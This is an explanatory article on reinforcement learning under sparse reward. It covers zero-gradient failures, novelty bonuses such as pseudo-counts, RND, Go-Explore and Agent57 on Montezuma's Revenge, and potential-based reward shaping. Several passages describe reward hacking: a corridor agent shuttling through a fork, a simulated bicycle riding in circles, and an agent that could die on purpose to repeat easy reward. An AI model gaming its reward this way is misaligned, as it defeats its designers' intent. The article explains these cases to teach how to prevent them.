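# Reinforcement learning without an external reward: why agents fail, and how reward design shapes what they explore

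## How an agent learns from reward, and why it learns nothing when reward never comes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The program acts without being shown the right answers and receives a reward in the form of a number. A learning rule then makes the actions that came before high rewards more likely. Researchers have trained programs this way to play Go and Atari games, control robots and, more recently, reason better in language. If the reward is always zero, the rule has no basis for favoring one action over another. Many tasks present this problem to an untrained program. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, for example, the program doesn't reach the exit and so receives no reward. Designers therefore add other rewards, which shape what the program explores, sometimes at the expense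 of the task.

### States, actions and the return

The program that learns is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each step $t$ the environment is in some *state* $s_t$ (in a video game, roughly what the screen shows). The agent takes an *action* $a_t$, such as a button press, and the environment moves to a new state and delivers a *reward* $r_t$, a number. The agent's *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes those probabilities, and learning means changing the network's parameters, $\theta$. One run from start to finish is an *episode*.

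An agent that always grabbed the largest immediate reward would never sacrifice a chess piece to win the game. Algorithms therefore aim at the *return*, the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number below one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives with the twentieth action is worth $0.99^{19}$, or about 0.83, at the moment of the first action. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is worth 0.14. Discounting keeps the sum finite when episodes go on forever, and it makes a quick success worth more than a slow one. If every reward is zero, every return is zero too, whatever the discount factor.

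### What the learning rules do with zeros

One large family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. Its simplest member, REINFORCE, plays an episode and then changes the parameters like this, with $\alpha$ as a small step size:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. The return multiplies this term, so a positive return makes the action more likely next time, a negative return makes it less likely, and a return of zero makes the term zero. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) point out in *Zero Collapse* that in basic REINFORCE, an episode with zero return therefore contributes nothing to the update, and a whole batch of such episodes leaves the policy unchanged.

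When none of the agent's samples contain a reward, the gradient estimated from them is zero. The true gradient, which averages over everything the policy might do, needn't be exactly zero if success is possible at all. But Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, prove that its length approaches zero as rewards become sparser. The agent also can't learn from returns that are always the same, even if they aren't zero, because learning needs some actions to turn out better than others. If every action led to a return of 5, single updates would change the parameters, but the changes would cancel out on average.

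Q-learning, the other classic approach, works with estimates. The agent keeps a value $Q(s,a)$ for the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Mostly it takes the action with the highest value. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, $s'$. When $r = 0$ everywhere, values that start at zero never change, because the bracket is always zero. Values that start at random shrink toward zero, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Once they have settled, the largest of them, ignoring sign, has some size $M$ and must equal $\gamma$ times one of the values, so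 $M$ is at most $\gamma M$. Since $\gamma$ is below one, $M$ must be zero. All actions in all states then have the same value, so choosing the best action only means breaking a tie.

An agent can still explore without reward if its initial value estimates are high. The estimate for each action falls when the agent tries it, while those for untried actions stay high, so the agent works through its options fairly systematically until the estimates are no longer inflated.

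### A corridor with twenty forks

An agent has to find its way through a corridor with 20 forks. At each fork, one turn leads on and the other ends the attempt, and the correct turns follow no pattern. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit beyond the last fork and no reward for anything else.

An agent that turns at random gets through with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. It has about a 9 per cent chance of getting through at least once in its first 100,000 attempts. Ten more forks would push the average above a billion. An attempt that ends at the twentieth fork gets the same zero reward as one that ends at the first, so the agent can't tell from the reward which came closer. The true gradient does point towards the correct turn at every fork, but its slope at each is only about one in two million (with one adjustable parameter per fork and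 no discounting), and the agent doesn't observe that slope, only a very long run of zero rewards.

Then one attempt succeeds, and things change fast. Suppose the parameter at each fork is the log-odds of turning the correct way, the step size is 1 and there is no discounting. All 20 turns of the lucky attempt have a return of 1, so REINFORCE makes all 20 more likely at once. Each one only goes from 0.50 to 0.62, but the probabilities multiply:

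| Successes so far | Chance of the correct turn at each fork | Average attempts until the next success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 0.62 | about 13,100 |
| 2 | 0.71 | about 1,050 |
| 3 | 0.76 | about 220 |
| 4 | 0.80 | about 80 |

Failures between successes don't undo what the agent has learned, because their returns are zero. Almost 99 per cent of the attempts in the table come before the first success. But with a step size of 0.1 instead of 1, the first success would raise each probability only to 0.51, and the second would still be about 640,000 attempts away.

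Basic Q-learning learns more slowly from a success. The first success raises the value of only one action, the correct turn at fork 20. The value of the turn before it rises only when the agent next reaches fork 20, which takes about half a million attempts. Value continues to spread back down the corridor one fork at a time, which takes roughly two million attempts in all. Practical versions store past steps and replay them, so one success can be enough to carry value back to the entrance.

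Almost none of the million attempts were necessary. Every failure reveals a correct turn, the one the agent didn't take, but the reward doesn't include this information. An agent that recorded these turns and always repeated the ones it knew would get through in 21 attempts at worst and 11 on average.

Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, make the same point with a problem that has since become a standard test, the "deep sea". A diver starts at the top left of an N-by-N grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right each time. A chest at the bottom right holds either treasure or a bomb, and the diver reaches it only by moving right at every step. Each step along that route also carries a small penalty, so an agent that always acts on its best current estimate learns to stay away. An agent that moves at random takes $2^N$ episodes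 on average to find the chest, which is more than a quadrillion when N is 50. An agent that assumes treasure until it has evidence of a bomb needs a number of episodes that grows only in proportion to N. Osband and colleagues call the missing ability *deep exploration*, which means accepting a loss now to reach a place, several steps later, where there is something to learn.

The calculation holds only if the correct moves are arbitrary. A neural network that happened to favour "right" everywhere would go straight to the chest. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) notes that the usual version of the test blocks this shortcut by scrambling which action means "right" in each cell. With the shortcut blocked, real algorithms perform much as the calculation predicts. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), a plain actor-critic agent (a policy-gradient method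 with a learned estimate of the return) could not solve grids deeper than about 14 within 100,000 episodes. The paper's method, which steers towards uncertainty, reached the goal at depth 250 in 99 out of 100 runs, given a million episodes.

A richer environment gives the same result. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) placed agents in a three-dimensional maze from the game Doom that gave a reward of 1 for finding a vest and 0 otherwise. When episodes began at any of 17 places around the map, some of them close to the vest, a standard actor-critic agent could learn the task. When every episode began in one room, about 270 steps from the vest by the best route, the same algorithm with the same reward scored 0 per cent. Another standard algorithm, TRPO, averaged 26 per cent from that room with a median of zero, which is consistent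 with a few runs finding the vest by chance and the rest never finding it.

### Randomness and drift

An agent on zero reward doesn't sit still, and its activity is easy to mistake for learning.

Many algorithms add an *entropy bonus* to their objective, usually to stop the agent from settling too early on the first thing that worked. The entropy of a policy in a given state, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions, and the bonus pushes the policy towards an even spread. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the bonus is too large, the policy stays too random to use what it has found, and if it is too small, the policy may collapse early and stop exploring.

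Without reward, the entropy bonus still produces a gradient, but one with no information about the task. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this for a policy that draws its actions from a bell curve. The bonus directly changes the curve's width but not its centre, and only reward gives the centre a direction to move in. In the corridor, the most an entropy bonus can do is keep the choice at every fork at fifty-fifty, which is the policy that succeeds once in a million attempts. *Marginalized State Distribution Entropy Regularization in Policy Optimization* (2019) contrasts random actions, which produce a random walk that keeps doubling back over the same ground, with a mechanism that visits new states and is therefore more likely to come across a reward eventually.

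Drift is harder to spot because a freshly initialised network already favours some actions in some states, and this can look like a strategy even though it comes only from the random starting weights. Updates can then strengthen these preferences. Most practical algorithms train a *critic*, which predicts the return, and update the policy using the difference between the actual return and the prediction. If the critic wrongly predicts 0.3 and the return is 0, the policy shifts away from whatever the agent just did. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this exception to the rule that zero reward produces no update, and add that such updates need not move the agent back towards behaviour that earns reward.

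*Action Guidance* (2020), a paper on agents for real-time strategy games, found that its main agent sometimes failed to learn anything useful. The suspected cause was that many updates on episodes without reward had made the policy nearly deterministic before the agent had any reward to learn from. The fix was to skip the update whenever a batch contained no reward.

An agent can also fall back into the zero-reward region after it has learned something. Kumar and colleagues trained bidders in a simulated auction where bids below 5 lose and earn nothing, and the best bid is just above 5. Their agents started with bids around 10, where they received plenty of reward, and correctly learned to bid lower. But near the threshold, one slightly oversized update puts nearly all bids below 5, and the agent then gets no more information to learn from. With an actor-critic at one middling learning rate,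 all three runs improved, then dropped to almost no reward and stayed there for the rest of training. Capping the size of each update kept REINFORCE at high reward in every run they tried, though some actor-critic runs still collapsed.

### Rewards from outside the task and from inside the agent

Reward that the task itself pays, such as points or a completed level, is *extrinsic*. When it is zero at almost every step, it is *sparse*. *Intrinsic* reward is reward that the algorithm computes from the agent's own experience, without reference to the task: how rarely the agent has been in this state, say, or how badly it predicted what came next. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard way to combine the two,

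$$\bar r_t = r_t^{E} + \beta \, r_t^{I},$$

where $E$ marks the extrinsic part, $I$ the intrinsic part, and $\beta$ sets how much the intrinsic part counts. Designers usually fix $\beta$ by hand, and results depend heavily on the choice. If the intrinsic part is too large, as Cho and Tran warn, it can drown out the extrinsic reward to the point where the agent fails to register that it has completed the task.

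Intrinsic reward is one of three common remedies for sparse reward, along with *reward shaping* and *proxy rewards*. Shaping adds extra rewards to guide the agent towards the task's goal. In the corridor, a designer could add a reward of 0.1 for each correct turn, but only if they knew the route. The agent would then get feedback on each of its 20 coin-flip choices, instead of only after a one-in-a-million lucky run.

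A proxy reward is given for something measurable in place of what the designer wants. Rewarding the agent for every step an attempt lasts would work well in the corridor, because an attempt there lasts only as long as the agent keeps turning the correct way. In a game where the agent can survive by hiding in a corner, it learns to hide there if given the same reward.

A *novelty bonus* is an intrinsic reward for reaching states that the agent has seldom or never visited. It requires no knowledge of the route. The agent receives the bonus when it reaches fork 2 and again when it reaches fork 3, and the bonus shrinks for places it has seen many times. This makes it appealing for games like Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never scores. However, the agent gets the same bonus for reaching a new dead end as for reaching a new stretch of the route.

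Adding a reward doesn't help if the added reward is also zero. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small language model to find paths through star-shaped graphs with ten arms of ten nodes each, rewarding only a correct final answer. The model never produced one, so it never improved. They then tried two methods meant to provide denser reward by scoring individual steps of the model's reasoning. Both methods score a step by how much it raises the chance of finishing correctly, and estimate that chance by letting a model finish many times from that point. Because no attempt finished correctly, the estimates were zero before and after every step, so the reward for each step was zero too.

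Using a stronger model for the estimation produced non-zero scores for half or more of the steps, but the model in training still failed, and often degenerated into repeating characters or words. Training succeeded with the same reward and algorithm once easier graphs were mixed in, with five arms of five nodes, that the model could sometimes solve. Mixing in graphs with only two arms did not help, because the model learned to check two arms and then answer, which did not work on a graph with ten.

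An added reward that the agent does receive can lead to *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. This requires no malfunction or ill intent, because the update rules above use only rewards and returns, not the designer's intentions. Suppose the agent in the corridor can step back through a fork, and receives 0.1 for every correct turn, including repeats, on top of the 1 at the exit. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight to the exit gives a return of about 2.6, while shuttling back and forth through the first fork forever gives about 5.0. The better the agent's learning algorithm, the more reliably it will learn to shuttle. Potential-based shaping removes this incentive because loops earn nothing, but a designer who adds rewards by intuition may not notice the incentive until the agent has found it.

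## Montezuma's Revenge: a game where random play almost never scores

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari platform game from the 1980s in which the player searches an underground pyramid for keys and treasure. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and the rewards are far apart. For several years, many researchers treated progress on this one game as progress on exploration in general.

Most agents fail in the first room. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) divides the route to the first reward, a key, into five parts: climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. As in the corridor with 20 forks, the chances of completing each part multiply, and an agent that presses buttons at random gets a reward only about once in half a million steps. To leave the room, it then has to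 go back with the key and open one of two doors. Random play gets out only once every few million steps, according to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018).

In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning for video games in which a neural network estimates the value of each action from the screen. It reached human level in many Atari games. OpenAI noted in 2018 that Montezuma's Revenge was the only one where DQN scored 0 per cent of the human average, which is about 4,700 points in that game. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reports a new run of DQN that averaged 259 points in Breakout and 0 in Montezuma's Revenge.

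The rarity of the key only partly explains DQN's score of zero. DQN trained on 200 million frames, or about 50 million decisions at the usual four frames per decision. An agent that played at random throughout would reach the key about 100 times. But DQN uses a rule called *ε-greedy*, which presses a random button with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Designers usually start ε at 1 and lower it to a small value early in training. From then on, an agent that has found no reward mostly repeats actions it has arbitrarily come to favour, so it is even less likely to perform five different manoeuvres in the right order.

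### Why random exploration is enough for Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and earns points for each brick the ball hits. A paddle that moves at random sometimes hits the ball, so the agent scores almost immediately, and it scores more when the paddle happens to be in the right place.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measured this kind of difference in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, starting from the average return an agent gets if it takes a given action now and plays at random from then on. They computed this value for every action in every state of 155 environments, most of them shortened Atari games and other video game levels. In about two-thirds of the environments, an agent that always took the action with the highest value would play perfectly. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient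 algorithm, learned to play perfectly within five million steps in 80 of the 104 environments with this property, but in only 15 of the 51 without it.

The measure itself comes from a deliberately simple algorithm. At each point in the game, the algorithm tries every sequence of $k$ actions, plays on at random $m$ times after each sequence, and averages the returns. It then keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next point. With $A$ possible actions and episodes of $T$ steps, this takes

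$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{H}, \qquad H = k + \log_A m$$

steps in total. The *effective horizon* is the smallest $H$ with which the algorithm finds perfect play at least half the time. It is large if the agent has to look many moves ahead before random play tells it anything, or if it needs a huge number of random playouts to see a difference between two actions.

The effective horizon is about as long as the whole episode if only one sequence of actions earns a reward, as in the corridor with 20 forks. If every correct action earns a reward, it is close to 1 and hardly depends on the episode's length. Delaying all those rewards until the end doesn't increase it, because better choices still lead to higher returns under random play, so a long delay alone doesn't make a game hard to learn. The first 50 steps of Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road, have an effective horizon of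 at most 10.2. PPO and DQN both solve them in under 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst case for a game of that size is about $10^{25}$.

In the environments that PPO solved, the resulting estimates had a rank correlation of 0.81 with PPO's actual training times, compared with 0.24 for worst-case estimates. The calculation requires a complete table of a deterministic game's states, which is infeasible for a full-length Atari game, but the reasoning still applies to the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Random play there almost always returns zero whether the first move was good or bad, so an agent needs an enormous number of playouts to tell the moves apart.

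### Counting visits to screens that never repeat

The simplest novelty bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. It shrinks at the same rate as the uncertainty in an average as observations accumulate. Such bonuses come with mathematical guarantees in environments with few states, but in this form they are useless in Atari games. The exact same screen seldom appears twice, so nearly every count is zero and all screens look equally new.

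Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. They trained a density model, which assigns a probability to each screen based on the screens the agent has seen so far. Their model shrinks the screen to 42 by 42 grey pixels and predicts each pixel from its neighbours. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a screen before the model learns from it, and $\rho'$ the probability straight afterwards. If the model were simply counting, with $\hat N$ earlier sightings of this screen among $\hat n$ screens in all, the two probabilities would be

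$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}.$$

Solving these for $\hat N$ gives the pseudo-count:

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

The pseudo-count is high when one more look at a screen barely changes the model. If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, $\hat N$ is about 2. If it rises only from 0.02 to 0.0201, $\hat N$ is about 196. An unseen screen that resembles familiar ones can therefore have a pseudo-count well above zero. The agent's intrinsic reward was

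$$r^I = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}},$$

which is 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.035 at a pseudo-count of 2 and about 0.0036 at 196.

After 50 million frames, a DQN agent with this bonus had visited 15 of the 24 rooms, while the same agent without it had visited two. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points at that stage and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600. Bellemare and colleagues had also changed DQN's learning rule to use the actual return from the rest of the episode as well as the estimated value of the next state. Without that change, the agent still explored much more than an agent with no bonus, but its performance soon deteriorated.

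The score also depended on whether losing a life ended the episode. With A3C, an actor-critic algorithm, the same kind of bonus led to an average of 1,127 points when episodes lasted until the game was over, and 142 when every lost life ended the episode. One likely reason is that ending the episode at a lost life cuts off all future bonuses, which makes any risky jump look worse than it is.

The bonus failed on Pitfall, a jungle game with even rarer rewards, where the agent loses points for touching a hazard. A3C averaged −9 without the bonus and −156 with it. A 2017 follow-up, *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, used a neural network as the density model. Salimans and Chen list its score on Montezuma's Revenge as about 3,700.

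### Random network distillation

Pseudo-counts are hard to scale up to the many parallel copies of a game that large training runs use. Burda and colleagues proposed a simpler measure of novelty, *random network distillation* (RND), which needs two neural networks. The first, the target $f$, has random weights that never change, so it turns each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers. The second, the predictor $\hat f$, trains on the screens that the agent visits and learns to output the same numbers. The intrinsic reward is the predictor's squared error:

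$$r^I = \lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \rVert^2.$$

Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the error is low in rooms the agent has visited often and high in new ones. The target always gives the same output for the same screen, so the method also avoids the noisy TV problem, in which an agent rewarded for failing to predict the next screen gets stuck at a source of randomness.

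Burda and colleagues estimated the intrinsic and extrinsic returns separately and treated the end of a game differently in each. The intrinsic return continues past "game over", so a difficult jump towards an unknown room can be worth trying even if it usually ends the game. The agent can still find new things in the next game. The extrinsic return has to stop at "game over", because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. A bug once removed this safeguard, and the team found out only because the agent's score predictions rose and fell in a regular cycle.

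Without any reward for the score, RND agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. When the score was also rewarded, they averaged 8,152 points after almost two billion frames, compared with an average human score of 4,753. PPO without a bonus averaged 2,497 in the same experiment, so random exploration does get past the first key if it has enough time. RND averaged about 10,000 in a larger experiment with 1,024 copies of the game running in parallel. In a smaller but longer experiment, one run found all 24 rooms and completed the first level, with 17,500 points.

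The bonus also often led an agent that had collected all the points it could reliably get to jump back and forth over a skull or move in between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

A more serious weakness is that RND did not lead agents to plan. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens any one door and then disappears. The final room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn points immediately. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those lost points, and the agents only rarely stumbled on the solution. On Pitfall, RND's average score was −3. A successor, *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), also tested on Montezuma's Revenge, trains the target network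 too, instead of leaving it random.

### Detachment, and an agent that goes back

A novelty bonus rewards an agent for visiting a place only while the place is new. In *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Stanley and Clune (2018) argue that agents therefore lose track of areas they haven't finished exploring, a problem called *detachment*.

In one example, an agent starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, using up the bonuses for new places along the way. A few random moves then take it into the east maze, where everything is new, and it explores that one completely. The unexplored half of the west maze still offers bonuses, but the path to it no longer does. By now the network may also have lost the ability to follow that path, because training on new experience tends to overwrite old skills. The agent has no reason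 to go back, so exploration stalls.

Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an explicit record of where it has been. It groups similar game states into *cells* and stores each cell in an archive, together with the best sequence of actions found so far for reaching it. Then it repeats four steps:

1. Pick a cell from the archive, optionally favouring promising ones such as recent discoveries.
2. Return to that cell without exploring on the way.
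3. Explore from there by taking random actions.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace the stored route to an old cell if the new one is better, for example because it scores more.

This phase uses no neural network and explores entirely at random. But the random play starts at the edge of the known area, so it never has to get through the first room again by luck.

The result is a fixed list of button presses, which fails as soon as the game changes slightly. A second phase therefore trains a neural network, using a method from Salimans and Chen. The network starts near the end of a recorded solution, where it needs only a few correct moves. Once it succeeds often enough, training moves the starting point back a little, and this repeats until the network can play from the beginning. Salimans and Chen used a recording of a human player, while Go-Explore uses a solution it found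 itself.

Stanley and Clune ran two versions. One defined cells by shrinking the screen image. The other defined them using domain knowledge, meaning facts about the game that the designers had chosen as important. These were the character's position, the room, the level and the number of keys held for Montezuma's Revenge, and the position and room for Pitfall. In both versions, the final network received only the screen image as input.

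| | Montezuma's Revenge: rooms found while exploring | Montezuma's Revenge: average score of final networks | Pitfall: rooms found while exploring | Pitfall: score of final network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No domain knowledge | 37 | 35,410 | 22 | none, as exploration found no reward |
| With domain knowledge | 238 | 469,209 | all 255 | over 21,000 |

The famous scores, including the best runs of over two million points, all come from the version with domain knowledge. Without it, Go-Explore still scored about three times as much on Montezuma's Revenge as the best earlier agents that used no demonstrations, but it failed on Pitfall. Stanley and Clune think this is because many rooms in Pitfall look identical, so different places end up in the same cell when the images are shrunk.

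The comparison with RND isn't quite fair. Go-Explore returned to cells by loading a saved game, so it solved the first level 45 times faster than it would have by replaying the moves. RND had no saved games and trained with *sticky actions*, in which the game randomly repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The final Go-Explore networks only had to handle a random delay at the start of the game. That is a much easier test, judging by Salimans and Chen's agent, which scored 74,500 points and lost little from such delays but averaged only 10,000 with sticky actions.

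Go-Explore's success fits the detachment theory but doesn't prove it, because the algorithm differs from bonus-based agents in so many other ways.

### The bonuses did little for other games

Researchers usually tuned their bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and then tested them on a few similar games. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, checked how well this worked. They added each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. They trained the agent for 200 million frames with sticky actions and compared the results with those of ε-greedy exploration on 60 games.

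On Montezuma's Revenge the bonuses clearly helped. RND and two versions of pseudo-counts all averaged close to 5,000 points, so RND was no better than the older pseudo-count method. On the six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses did not visibly differ from ε-greedy, except on Gravitar, where ε-greedy was clearly better. Over all 60 games, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. After 50 million frames, for example, pseudo-counts had raised the average score in Seaquest from about 4,900 to 19,200, but lowered it in Robotank from 62 to 5.

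Tuning didn't explain the results, which stayed broadly the same when Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned two of the bonuses on five ordinary games. Extending training to a billion frames didn't help with the hard games either, except that RND improved on Montezuma's Revenge.

A better explanation is that some of the "hard" games were hard only for DQN. Venture, for example, seemed to need an exploration bonus with PPO but not with Rainbow. In Burda and colleagues' experiments, PPO scored 0 without a bonus and 1,859 with RND. Rainbow scored about 1,460 after 50 million frames without any bonus, and adding RND did not improve its score. Rainbow stores past experience and replays surprising steps more often, so it may learn more from a rare success.

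The study does underrate RND as a complete method. In an earlier version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that they had used only RND's bonus, without the other techniques in the RND paper that had been critical to its results. This omission weakens the case against RND but doesn't affect the argument that exploration methods shouldn't be judged by a single game.

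### How much novelty should count

The right weight $\beta$ for the intrinsic reward varies widely between bonuses. On Montezuma's Revenge, the best weight that Ali Taïga and colleagues found was 0.1 for pseudo-counts with a neural density model and 0.00005 for RND. These weights differ by a factor of 2,000, partly because the raw bonuses have very different sizes. Researchers usually try a list of values and keep the one with the highest score.

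Burda and colleagues made the two rewards easier to weight by dividing the intrinsic reward by the running standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, which keeps its size stable. They then gave the extrinsic reward a weight of 2 and the intrinsic reward 1. But this doesn't determine how much exploration a particular game needs. DeepMind's agent Never Give Up explored heavily in every game. It did well on several hard exploration games but played Surround about as badly as a random agent, while a similar agent without the intrinsic reward played Surround perfectly.

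Its successor, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), adjusts the weight during training. It trains a family of 32 policies, each with its own $\beta$ and discount factor. Before each episode, a simple selection algorithm picks one policy, usually one that has recently brought high game scores but sometimes another. The agent can therefore explore heavily early on and less later, or hardly at all in a game that doesn't require it.

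Agent57 also combines two kinds of novelty:

$$r^I_t = r^{\text{episodic}}_t \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\}, 5\}.$$

The first factor measures how new a screen is within the current episode. The second, $\alpha_t$, comes from RND and measures how new it is over the whole of training. Since $\alpha_t$ multiplies the first factor by between 1 and 5 and so can't reduce it, a familiar room still gives some reward in each new episode. This should make detachment less likely, because the agent continues to be rewarded for retracing the path to an unfinished area.

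Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, and it used no human demonstrations. But it needed a huge amount of play, and its final scores were measured after 90 billion frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that a later agent, MEME, reached human level with about 200 times less experience. After 200 million frames, MEME scored about 862,000 in Asterix, more than Agent57 did after 90 billion, but it was still far behind Agent57 in Alien.

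In 2026, Nguyen and Nguyen trained a small network to predict a separate weight $\beta(s)$ for the intrinsic reward in each state. The network learns to make the weighted intrinsic reward correlate with the extrinsic return that follows, so novelty counts for more in states from which the agent tends to succeed. They tested this on five small grid worlds instead of Atari games. In the four that involved doors, keys or objects, agents with learned weights generally learned faster and more reliably than agents with fixed weights. In two of these four, the weights had mostly dropped to near their minimum by the end of training, as they should once the agent knows what to do.

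In the fifth environment, a large empty room with a reward only at the goal, the method had no clear advantage. Most attempts returned zero, so the intrinsic reward had nothing to correlate with, and the weight stayed close to its starting value. The same would happen in Montezuma's Revenge until the agent found the first key.

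## The bicycle and the boat race: progress rewards that pay for going in circles

A designer who knows where the goal is can reward the agent for getting closer to it instead of relying on novelty. Researchers were already doing this in the 1990s, and they soon found that an agent can keep earning these rewards without ever reaching the goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

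Suppose for simplicity that the reward was one point per metre gained towards the goal. If the goal is far away, riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres takes the bicycle about 60 metres towards the goal and then 60 metres back. Each lap earns 60 points and leaves the bicycle where it started. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points, so the agent earns more by circling if it has time for at least 17 laps.

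A penalty of one point per metre lost would have reduced the net reward for each lap to zero. Designers create the same problem whenever they reward a rise in some quantity but don't penalize a fall, as one designer did when rewarding healing in Pokémon Red.

### Charging for the way back

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to set the penalty so that it always cancels the reward. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi$, a function that gives every state a number, ideally a higher one for states from which the agent can expect to do well. Each step from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

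$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor that the agent already uses. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape. The agent earns reward for going uphill and loses it for going downhill. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a policy is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it.

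The proof takes a few lines. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for an agent that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. Let $G$ be the return from the task's own rewards $r_0, \dots, r_{N-1}$. With the extra reward, the return becomes

$$G' = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i \left[ r_i + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i) \right].$$

When the agent arrives in a state $s_i$ along the way, it gains $\gamma^i\Phi(s_i)$, and when it leaves, it loses exactly the same amount. The sum therefore collapses like a folding telescope, and only the two ends remain:

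$$G' = G + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the episode goes on forever and the potential is bounded, the middle term shrinks to zero because $\gamma$ is below one. The only remaining difference is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts. It changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, which matters because real agents rarely reach the optimum.

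### A loop with three states

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Three places, A, B and C, form a one-way ring. From C the agent can continue to A or leave the ring for a goal, which gives a reward of 20 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

One designer adds 5 points for each step that brings the agent closer to C but subtracts nothing for steps away from it. Another uses potential-based shaping, where $\Phi$ is 0 at A, 5 at B, 10 at C and 0 at the goal.

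| | Reward for progress only | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward, A to B | 5 | 4.5 |
| Extra reward, B to C | 5 | 4 |
| Extra reward, C to A | 0 | −10 |
| Extra reward, C to goal | 0 | −10 |
| Total return from A, straight to the goal | 25.7 | 16.2 |
| Total return from A, circling forever | 35.1 | 0 |

With the first designer's rewards, the best policy never reaches the goal. With the second designer's, an agent that circles gets 4.5, then 4, then loses 10, which adds up to $4.5 + 3.6 - 8.1 = 0$ after discounting. The two returns in the right-hand column equal the returns without shaping, because $\Phi$ is 0 at the agent's starting point.

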